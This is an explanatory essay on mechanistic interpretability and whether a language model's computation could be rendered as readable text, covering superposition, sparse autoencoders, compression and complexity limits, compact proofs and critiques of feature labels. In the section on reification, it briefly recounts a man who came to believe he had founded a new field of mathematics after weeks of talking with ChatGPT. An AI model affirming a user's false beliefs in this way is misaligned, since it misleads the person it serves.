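# Translating a neural network into plain text: what it would take and where it fails

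## What a language model contains that could be translated

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which perform very long sequences of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations are set by training on text rather than by a programmer. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what the models learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what models have learned by examining their internal computation. Translating a network into plain text would mean completing that work and expressing the results in sentences, diagrams or code that a person can read and that accurately describe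 what the network computes.

### The next-token distribution

Models work on tokens, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines as symbols from a finite vocabulary, such as bytes or fragments of words. Take the prompt "She filled the kettle and put it on the". With invented numbers, and counting each word as one token, a model might return this:

| Next token | Probability |
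|---|---|
| stove | 0.58 |
| hob | 0.16 |
| counter | 0.09 |
| table | 0.05 |
| all other tokens together | 0.12 |

The full list, called the next-token distribution, has a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) uses the example "The cat sat on the", where even "democracy" and "purple" have low probabilities. To produce text, software picks a token from the list, say "stove", appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. If "stove" had probability 0.58 and "and" has probability 0.30 in the new list, then the continuation "stove and" has probability 0.58 × 0.30 = 0.174. The probability of a whole page is a longer product of the same kind.

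The network can't be a table of next-token probabilities, with one row per context, that somebody could print out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 contexts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Each needs a row of 100,000 probabilities, so the table would hold 10^5005 numbers, whereas a network with a trillion weights holds 10^12.

In 2000, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent pointed out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a full table of probabilities for ten-word sequences from a 100,000-word vocabulary would need 10^50 − 1 free parameters. The n-gram models of the time stored tables only for the last few words of context, and only for combinations that appeared in the training text. Bengio and colleagues instead gave each word a short learned list of numbers and used a small network to compute the probabilities from those lists. Words with similar roles ended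 up with similar lists, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" could also raise the probability of "A dog was running in a room". On a corpus of about 1.2 million English words, the network reached a perplexity of 265, against 348 for a good table-based model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

No row of the big table exists, then, until someone supplies the context. The network computes it on the spot.

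### Three objects of translation

Translating a language model could mean translating its distribution over outputs, its weights, or its activations on one particular text. Each would require a quite different document.

A readable version of the distribution would be rules about the model's behaviour, such as "after a phrase about putting a kettle somewhere, favour the names of kitchen surfaces". Anyone who can query the model can write such rules without looking inside it. Barez and colleagues call this behavioural interpretability and note that it rests on a finite set of test inputs. Because there are 10^5000 possible contexts, a rule that passes every test may still fail in a context nobody tested.

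A readable version of the weights would be a program or a wiring diagram. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program, which is a list of machine instructions without the original source code or variable names. The comparison offers a way around the size of the table. An engineer who takes apart a compiled program doesn't try every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. The weights are likewise a finite description of what the model does on every input.

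Researchers have produced such a reading for very small models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with at most two layers and many of the usual components removed. A model with no layers is equivalent to a table of which token tends to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack". For a one-layer model, multiplying out the weights gives further tables, with entries of the form "if A appeared earlier and the present token is B, raise the probability of C". Each entry is easy to read, but each table pairs every token with every other, which comes to 10^10 entries for a vocabulary of 100,000. GPT-3, the large model of the day, had 96 layers and all the components missing from these small models.

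Researchers continue to study the weights of language models, though most effort has gone elsewhere. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes methods that split the weights into simple components that add up to the original network, so that on any given text one can switch off any combination of the unneeded components. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complained in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field concentrates on activations and pays little attention to how the weights compute them.

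Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes one text. Olah compares them to the contents of a program's memory partway through a run. A readable version would be a note such as "domestic scene, someone making tea, next word is a surface that can hold a kettle". Methods for writing such notes now exist. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, a model was completing a rhyming couplet, and the explanation of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model had output the word. The technical account by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes a pair of language models. A verbalizer turns the activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Each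 note covers only one token of one text, and it can be wrong. In one case that Anthropic reports, an explanation included the false claim that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

### The parts of the network

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. In small models it has hundreds of dimensions and in large ones up to tens of thousands. If h is the stream after a given layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

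h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions. At the final "the" of the kettle prompt, it might bring in information from "kettle". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

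Because each component only adds to the residual stream, the stream's final value is a sum of contributions, one from each component, which helps anyone trying to take the network apart. But the individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to match. The rotated network would have different weights and activations but exactly the same next-token distribution. So a complete set of rules about the distribution would not tell a reader what the numbers inside are, and a text about the inside should not depend on the value of any particular number in the stream.

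Neurons look like a more promising place to start. They are the hidden units of the MLP, and each layer typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a simple function, which in the classic version replaces negative values with zero. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, say that a neuron fires when the resulting activation is positive, and they give "legal clauses" as an example of a neuron's description. In the ideal case that Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron stands for blue if its activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if forcing the activation up or down moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Without that last condition, the neuron's activation might merely correlate with the word while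 something else influences the output.

Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron fires on unrelated inputs, which may be as different as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew. Any short description of such a neuron will be either incomplete or a list of unconnected things.

This is why researchers turned to features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one property of the text. Olah gives the example of word vectors with one direction for singular against plural and another for large against small. Neither direction has to match a single neuron, since a direction can involve many neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons and attention heads, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses. Such a hypothesis can be wrong, and researchers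 haven't settled what would make one right. Olah says a satisfying definition of "feature" is surprisingly hard to find. If any function of the input counted, "car or cat" would be as good a feature as "car", and he thinks it plainly isn't.

Superposition is the usual explanation for how a network could hold more features than it has neurons, though some researchers dispute it. The feature directions overlap a little, which does little harm because few features are active at the same time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through a small case, with five feature directions in a plane, 72° apart like the points of a regular pentagon. Suppose the neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1. Measuring the activation along direction 1 gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The three features that are off measure −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5,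 so a network that discards negative values still correctly identifies which features are on. If features 1 and 3 are on instead, each measures only 0.19, while feature 2, which is off, measures 0.62. So even two active features can be too many for two dimensions. Higher dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this overlap. It is a second, much simpler network, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as two layers with a very wide middle. Its training has two aims: to reproduce the activations of the model under study, and to do so with only a few of the middle units active at once. Each middle unit has its own direction, and together the directions form a dictionary. For the final "the" of the kettle prompt, the result might look like

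activation ≈ 3.1 × (kitchen equipment) + 2.2 × (a place comes next) + 0.7 × (household routine)

with some error left over. The numbers are invented, and so, in an important sense, are the words. Training yields directions with no labels attached, and somebody still has to work out that one of them means "kitchen equipment".

### The claim that a network cannot be read

People often describe a language model as a highly compressed probability distribution that nobody can parse into relationships a person could read. This description contains three claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

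Describing the network as a probability distribution is accurate for its outputs but misleading about the rest of it. A payroll program also defines a table, with an amount for every possible set of hours and tax codes, and nobody infers from this that the program has no readable parts. The distribution doesn't determine how the network computes it, since the rotated copies have different weights but produce the same distribution.

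The word "compressed" is correct in a precise sense. A good predictor can be turned into a good compressor by giving likely texts short codes and unlikely texts long ones. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, to shrink speech recordings to 16.4% of their raw size, compared with 30.3% for the specialised audio format FLAC. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved an exact version of this link. Any efficient language model can be turned into a compressor that uses at most two bits more than the model's probabilities imply, so a text with probability 1/1024 takes at most 12 bits. A compressor can also be turned into an equally good model, provided that it preserves the alphabetical order of texts.

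These results use a model to compress text. They don't address whether the model's weights have a structure that a person could describe. Getting from "compressed" to "no short faithful account exists" requires a separate argument, which depends on what the account has to preserve.

The claim that matters most for a translator is "cannot be parsed." *Explainable AI (XAI)*, in Communications of the ACM, makes this claim forcefully. Earlier writers held that researchers must either extract the meaning presumed to lie in a network's hidden layers or concede defeat, and the paper recommends conceding. It draws on objections that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised against neural networks more than three decades ago. The claim is too strong if it covers all networks, because the tables that Elhage and colleagues extracted are a legible parse. Their evidence leaves the question open for large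 models, which their paper says they were still a very long way from fully reverse engineering.

Olah replies to the worry about size that compiled operating systems are enormous too, and that engineers often come to understand them eventually. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and he doesn't promise that the explanation will be short. The comparison makes networks seem a little easier to understand than they are. People wrote the operating system, and they mostly kept one thing in one place in memory because that is easier to program. Training doesn't have to keep things separate in this way, as the polysemantic neurons show.

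### The order of work

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, whether the object is an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: take it apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, the fault may lie in the description or in the way the thing came apart, and the work goes back to one or the other. A translator also has a decision to make beforehand and some assembly to do afterwards, which gives the following order:

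1. Decide what the text must preserve, and how much error is acceptable.
2. Choose the parts to describe, for instance neurons or features.
3. Write a description of each part, or a free text about a whole activation.
4. Test the writing on new texts, and by changing the part in question and watching the output.
5. Join the descriptions that survive into an account of how the parts act on one another.

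For the kettle prompt, a finished account would name the features active at the last "the", trace them to the earlier tokens they depend on, and predict how much switching off one of those features would lower the probability of "stove".

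## Deciding what the text must preserve, and whether it can fit

Several writers argue that a trained network holds too much information to fit in any text that a person could read and absorb. Their argument is strong if the text must preserve everything the network does, but much weaker if it can preserve less.

### The argument from complexity

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, begin by noting that the code defining an image-recognition network is fewer than 100 lines long, and that students learn to understand it. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, but nobody can say how the network decides that a picture shows a cat.

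Lillicrap and Kording argue that some skills can be compressed into a few rules and others can't. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody has found such rules for Go, though people have long tried to distil the game into books. Lillicrap and Kording think Go has a heavy tail of rules, meaning that however many you learn, the ones you left out still matter a lot. A network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity, and they expect a network with a broad range of human-level skills to be even harder to compress.

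Balloons are their example of why the world is hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so people learn them one at a time, and they do the same for roughly 30,000 categories of object. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from the world, so if the world doesn't compress, the model won't either. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, had stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and the shrunken networks were no easier to read.

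Lillicrap and Kording argue that physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, without tracking the atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past. A brain may not allow such a summary, because each cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. The two recommend studying a network's architecture, learning rule and training objective, which can be described briefly, instead of the trained network. They don't claim to have proved that the trained network is unreadable. They say somebody may yet find an intermediate language for it, and their test is whether a person who knew that language could write a powerful Go program directly, without training anything.

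Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that readers limit how much an explanation can preserve. An explanation translates from the language of computation into the language of some practice, such as medicine. It also compresses, because too much information overwhelms people. Anything short of a complete listing of parameters and activations loses something, and since explanations have a maximum size while models keep growing, explanations of larger models have to leave out more.

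Sarkar thinks explanation will probably lose this race, but that losing matters less than it seems. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled" has explained being late without describing any neurons. Similarly, engineers model the flow of water with equations that don't include its molecules.

Rao (2025) gives the mathematical version in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f. The complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. In the Complexity Gap Theorem, Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, g's shortest program would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

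The theorem is correct but guarantees very little, because the explanation could be wrong about only one of the 10^5000 contexts a model might receive. K(f) is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour as the model. That program might be far smaller than the weights file, and no general procedure can compute its length.

Rao finds that the complexity of explaining a smooth function grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This sounds more damaging, but it can only be true of the worst functions in the class. A function that always returns 7 is smooth in any number of dimensions, and one line explains it.

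### Counting texts and networks

The same worry has a numerical form that doesn't depend on Go or balloons. Suppose the text may run to 15,000 words, about an hour's reading. Allow 10 bits a word, which amounts to a choice among 1,024 equally likely words each time. Compare that with a network of 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each:

text: 15,000 × 10 = 150,000 bits

weights: 8,000,000,000 × 4 = 32,000,000,000 bits

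There are then at most 2^150,000 different texts and 2^32,000,000,000 different settings of the weights. If each text identifies one setting, the share of settings that get a text is at most

2^150,000 ÷ 2^32,000,000,000 = 2^−31,999,850,000

A text that could single out any setting would need 3.2 billion words. Someone reading 350 words a minute for eight hours a day would take 52 years to read it.

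Some weight settings are duplicates that produce the same behaviour. Shuffling the neurons within a layer changes the network's weights without changing its behaviour, and a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 2^118,000 orderings. Over thirty layers, ignoring the order saves only 3.6 million of the 32 billion bits.

So almost no possible network has a 15,000-word text that fully specifies it. A trained network might still have one, because almost every setting of the weights produces gibberish and training finds the rare settings that don't. Similarly, hardly any arrangement of a million black and white pixels has a short description, but "a chessboard, eight squares by eight" describes one completely.

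Would it help to let the text make mistakes? Rao has a theorem on this too, for functions whose answers are pure chance. Take a function that answers yes or no to every 20-bit input, with a coin flip deciding each of the 1,048,576 answers. Almost certainly, every text shorter than about 189,000 bits will get at least a quarter of the answers wrong. The 15,000-word text therefore fails badly on a function far smaller than any language model. (Rao states the theorem for texts nearly as long as the full list of answers, which is too strong. A text could list three quarters of the answers and guess the rest, and it would get only about an eighth wrong. The proof works for texts up to about 18% of the length of the list.)

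Coin flips are the extreme case, though. If language were like that, no model could predict it at all.

The counting argument also doesn't apply to statements about only part of a network. "This neuron fires on Hebrew" is five words long however large the network is, and it can be true even if the network has no short complete description.

### Stored facts and general procedures

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much of a language model is like balloons and how much is like tic-tac-toe. The method compares the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the same kind of text. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs only 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of that passage. Whatever the reference model could predict just as well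 counts as generalisation. A model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have worked the answer out, so a correct answer alone doesn't prove memorisation.

To measure how much a network can memorise, researchers trained small transformers on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise from. The total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

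For 8 billion weights, 3.6 bits each would make 28.8 billion bits. That is a long extrapolation, because the models in their table of capacities all have fewer than 7 million weights. The figure also depends on the set-up:

| Source | What the network stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | about 3.6 |
| *Physics of Language Models* (2024) | factual knowledge | 2, or 0.7 with 4-bit weights |
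| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | random labels | about 0.78 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight for factual storage. For the 4-bit network in the counting argument, the relevant figure is the lowest in the table, 0.7 bits per weight. At that rate, 8 billion weights hold 5.6 billion bits, still 37,000 times the capacity of the text.

Lillicrap and Kording are therefore right that no readable text can include everything a large model may have memorised. But facts are the easiest part of a network to put into words, because a fact such as "Balloons are made of rubber or foil" is already plain text. An encyclopaedia is about as hard to summarise as a book can be, yet people can still read it. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is more than English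 Wikipedia and the textbooks combined but takes up less than two gigabytes. A translator could explain how the network looks facts up, give some examples and leave the rest in a database.

The procedures are the harder part, and there are some reasons to expect them to be more compact. At 3.6 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens has room for one memorised bit per 520 tokens, so it has to rely mostly on patterns that apply to many texts. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity fills, then start to learn reusable patterns as their memory of individual examples shrinks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's complexity often falls when it "groks", or generalises suddenly after a long period of memorising.

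None of this shows that a large model has only a few procedures. As in Go, most of its skill could come from a long tail of small special cases. The capacity measurements give an upper limit on how much a model can store, but they don't show how a particular model divides that storage.

### Does "compressed" imply "unparseable"?

People who conclude that a network is unparseable because it is compressed are probably thinking of something like a zip file. A perfectly compressed file looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If the weights were like that, no part of them would mean anything on its own.

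Networks aren't packed that tightly. A weight takes up 16 bits but can hold only about 3.5 bits of memorised data. *Physics of Language Models* found that cutting weights to 8 bits lost no stored knowledge, and other researchers have removed most neuron activity with little loss. The argument from perfect compression therefore doesn't apply, though spare capacity doesn't make a network readable.

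Compression can also help understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a pendulum, whose motion you could record as a long list of positions or as an equation with starting conditions. The equation is much shorter, and it also explains the motion. A zip file of the list would be shorter than the list too, but it would explain nothing. If a network is compressed, we know that it exploits regularities in text, but not whether the result is more like the equation or the zip file.

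Even a short, exact text may not be worth having. For example, a network might be trained on addition problems that its training script generates. The script and its random seed might fit on one page, and together they determine every weight. By Rao's measure, that page is an excellent description of the network, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. This is also a problem for the advice to study the learning rule instead of the trained result, because a reader could understand every line of the script and still have no idea what it produced.

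### Shortening the run instead of the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge whether an explanation is short by comparing it with the work of running the model on all its inputs. Their models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about a model's internals can prove how accurate it is by trying all of them, which takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Understanding the model should make it possible to prove this with fewer operations.

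Gross and colleagues analyzed one model and found that its attention component gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 12, 7, 40, 41, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the model outputs 41. They checked that the same account fitted all 151 models they had trained, then used it to prove a minimum accuracy. Wherever the account left something out, the proof had to assume that the missing part reduced accuracy as much as possible.

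| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| treat the model's separate pathways one at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| use more of the account of how they work | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The middle proof is four million times shorter than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof is sixteen times shorter again, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The models were just as accurate throughout, but less of that accuracy could be proved from the explanation.

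Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small leftover terms with no structure they could identify. These terms had little effect in practice, but without knowing how they combine, a proof has to use the worst case for each, and the worst cases accumulate from one component to the next. This happened in one-layer models, so the outlook for a hundred-layer model is poor unless somebody explains these terms.

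*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test for any causal account of a model, whatever method produced it. A more faithful account should give a tighter guarantee and a shorter proof.

Running a large model with 8 billion weights over 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 2 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 2.4 × 10^23 operations. By this measure, an explanation as long as the weights themselves would be an enormous reduction. It would still take decades to read, so Sarkar's limit on the reader still applies.

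Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wants something looser, a sketch of Python code that a person could write by hand, without training a model, and that could talk. One commenter asks how much loss of performance would be acceptable, over how wide a range of GPT-4's abilities, and in how many lines of code. Another guesses that decompiling even a tiny model trained on children's stories would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of spaghetti code. Nobody in the exchange settles these questions, but a translator has to settle them before starting.

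### What the reader already knows

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader starts with and on what the reader wants to do with it. For example, "My bus was cancelled" works as an explanation because the listener knows about buses. Similarly, "The model conjugates French verbs correctly" takes only six words for a reader who knows French, but any other reader would also need a grammar book's worth of rules.

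Rao's mathematics accounts for this with a constant. Changing the machine that runs the programs changes K by at most that constant, which theorists ignore because it becomes negligible for very complex functions. But when the machine is a human reader and the text is 15,000 words long, the constant may be the largest number in the calculation, because it includes everything the reader learned at school.

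The counting argument still holds, because no single reader can use 15,000 words to distinguish more than 2^150,000 networks. But the reader's knowledge affects which networks those are. Language models learn from things that people wrote, so they are much more likely than a random network to contain things that people have words for. How often they contain things that people have no words for is a separate problem.

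Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this hope into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory; the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within a certain "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define that class and to find a way of measuring "most".

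They also acknowledge that they give no arguments for the conjecture. They claim that interpretability research depends on it, because the work can't succeed if most of what matters in a model is beyond human understanding. That seems right, but it makes the principle a bet that researchers are making, which gives Lillicrap and Kording no reason to change their minds.

### Labels, and whether they mean anything

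Wentworth's essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* disputes the idea that neural networks are especially hard to read. In a textbook diagram of cause and effect, the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because its variables have names like "sprinkler" and "rain", but the mathematics doesn't use those names. If they were replaced with random strings, the model would work exactly as before, but the reader would have to discover what each variable stands for. Wentworth argues that this is the same task as finding out what a neuron stands for, and that nobody is any better at it.

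One reader replied that a method with fewer parameters is still more interpretable in the ordinary sense, since five unlabelled parameters are easier to work out than 5,000. The difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly helps anyone. Another reader doubted that flexible probabilistic models would need many fewer parameters than neural networks. Together, Wentworth and these replies make a good case that any system with a language model's knowledge, including a neural network, would be hard to read, which is a reason not to expect much from switching formats.

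Labels are also the main target of Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), who argue in *Reify This* that interpretability research rests on reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as though it were a thing. Their historical example is IQ. Early psychologists such as Charles Spearman looked for a single factor behind the results of mental tests and took it to be intelligence itself. They used factor analysis, which reduces many correlated measurements to a few underlying factors. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that this method will extract a factor from anything. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

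Weatherby and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder is factor analysis with more computing power. Anthropic's researchers used a language model to label its features. In later experiments by other groups, a feature active on "Homer takes us on an epic journey" was labelled "numeric values and related words". Weatherby and colleagues write that there are hundreds or thousands of senseless examples for every clean one. They regard Anthropic's best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, as cherry-picked. When researchers held that feature fixed and asked Claude what it was, it said it was the bridge.

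Weatherby and colleagues then extend their argument from features to chatbots. A chatbot supplies whatever idea seems to come next, and the result can feel like a discovery. Allan Brooks, a man in Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for three weeks and came to believe he had founded a new field of mathematics. Weatherby and colleagues ask how this differs from standard interpretability methods, in which researchers also question a language model and get answers that more or less fit. They point out that normal science would tightly constrain the next idea, for instance with a controlled experiment.

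They make a similar complaint about the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which describes a character and is also used to train the model to have it. They conclude that interpretability is "mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul". They don't think individual scepticism can fix this, because language models produce reified ideas faster than anyone can reject them. In their view, the remedy has to be social and political as well as technical.

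This objection is separate from the one about size, because a text could be short enough to read and still describe things that exist only in the researchers' vocabulary. It is a fair warning about automatic labels, and the Homer example is strong evidence for it. But the comparison with IQ fails in an important way, because researchers can turn up a feature and see what happens, whereas Spearman couldn't do this to the intelligence factor in a person. In the bridge case, the output changed much as the label would predict. That result supports one label among the roughly ten million features Anthropic reported, so it doesn't validate the rest.

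People can also catch bad labels by testing them on new texts. If a feature stands for numbers, it should fire on new texts that contain numbers. The proofs by Gross and colleagues show that an account of a network can support a proof rather than just sound plausible, at least when the network is very small.

### Choosing a level of fidelity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim they call Dmitry's Koan, that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that one must also choose how to measure precision, and a careless choice can make a bad description look good. An example in the thread under Bushnaq's post uses the model's loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. Say the original model has a loss of 2. Replacing one layer's activations with an approximation raises the loss to 3, and wiping them out raises it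 to 13. The approximation has "recovered" 10 of the 11 points that wiping them out added, or 91%. Yet the increase from 2 to 3 may be as large as the gap in loss between a good model and one trained with a small fraction of the computing power.

A translator must also decide whether the text has to match only the network's outputs or the intermediate steps as well. One program might find the largest of four numbers by sorting them, and another by comparing them in pairs. Both programs always give the same answer, so a description of the first would correctly predict the second's outputs but misdescribe how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness.

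In practice there are three levels to choose from, shown here for the prompt "She filled the kettle and put it on the":

| Level | What the text must allow a reader to do | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the model | rebuild the next-token distribution for every prompt | any prompt where the rebuilt model differs |
| Predict it on a class of inputs | say what the model will favour after sentences about putting kitchen objects somewhere | too many errors on new sentences of that kind |
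| Answer one question | say why "stove" beat "table" here | changing the supposed cause leaves the two probabilities as they were |

The arguments about size apply mainly to the first level. For a model with billions of weights, the stored facts alone would almost certainly make a first-level text far too long to read. At the second level, the text can ignore everything outside the chosen class, and Rao finds that explanations restricted to a region can be much simpler than global ones. But someone may later rely on the text outside that class. A rule about kettles may fail when the story moves to a campsite, so the text has to state where its rule applies.

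The third level suits the way people ask for explanations. Drawing on research in psychology and philosophy, Sarkar notes that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. The question "Why 'stove' and not 'table'?" may have a two-sentence answer even if nobody could describe the whole network, though that answer won't necessarily apply to the next prompt.

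The purpose of the translation should decide the level. An engineer who wants to correct one wrong answer can start with a single question. A regulator who wants assurance about medical advice needs the second level, with the class of inputs, the measure of error and the acceptable error written down before anyone looks at the results.

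## Choosing which parts of the network to describe

After deciding how faithful the text must be, a translator chooses what the text should describe. The main candidates are neurons and learned features. Neurons are already part of the network, so a translator can record their activations and switch them off without building anything. Learned features come from a separately trained network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

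From 2023 most researchers chose to describe features, because each neuron seemed to represent too many things at once. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are much more readable than people had thought. If they are right, a translator can describe the network itself instead of a learned approximation of it.

### Why researchers left neurons

A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. "Cats or cars" accurately describes what makes it fire, but doesn't explain why one neuron responds to both or how later layers tell them apart.

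Superposition offers an explanation for why a single neuron can respond to unrelated features. If a network combines features simply because they don't interfere with each other, then which features share a neuron is largely accidental, and another training run might have grouped them differently. Describing such neurons one by one would mostly record these accidental groupings.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) treated each feature as a combination of neurons and used an SAE to find these combinations. The researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. A person then rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the median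 neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also published in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Let x be the activations of one layer at one token. The SAE first computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

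f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and f lists how strongly each feature is on. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of recorded activations to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right part is the sparsity term, which is the total feature strength multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. They also keep every direction at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the sparsity term by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Some newer SAEs drop this term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

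Suppose a layer has only two neurons, both active at strength 1, so that x = (1, 1). The dictionary has one direction for each neuron and a third, (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. Rebuilding x from the two neuron directions takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of strength. Using the halfway direction takes only 1.41, so training pushes the SAE to use it. If the network stores a feature across both neurons, the SAE has found something that neither neuron shows alone.

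The same arithmetic can produce a feature that the network doesn't use as a unit. Suppose one neuron stands for "red" and the other for "balloon", and later layers use them separately. If red balloons appear often enough in the training text, the dictionary that gives the shortest description may still include a "red balloon" feature, because the objective measures only how briefly the SAE can describe the activations, not how the network uses them.

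The sparsity penalty also weakens the reconstruction. At λ = 0.2, the best strength for the halfway feature is 1.31 instead of 1.41, because the last 0.1 would increase the sparsity term more than it would reduce the error.

### What a dictionary gets wrong

The obvious way to test an SAE is to replace the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq reported in 2024 that doing this at a single layer usually made the model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires substituting several SAEs at once, which could make the predictions even worse. Newer SAEs may do better than the ones Bushnaq was discussing, but researchers should run this test before describing an SAE's features.

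A good result on the test wouldn't show that the dictionary is complete. Bushnaq points out that an SAE might capture half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a point. The missing features could be rare ones, which may matter most to a reader looking for dangerous or unusual behaviour.

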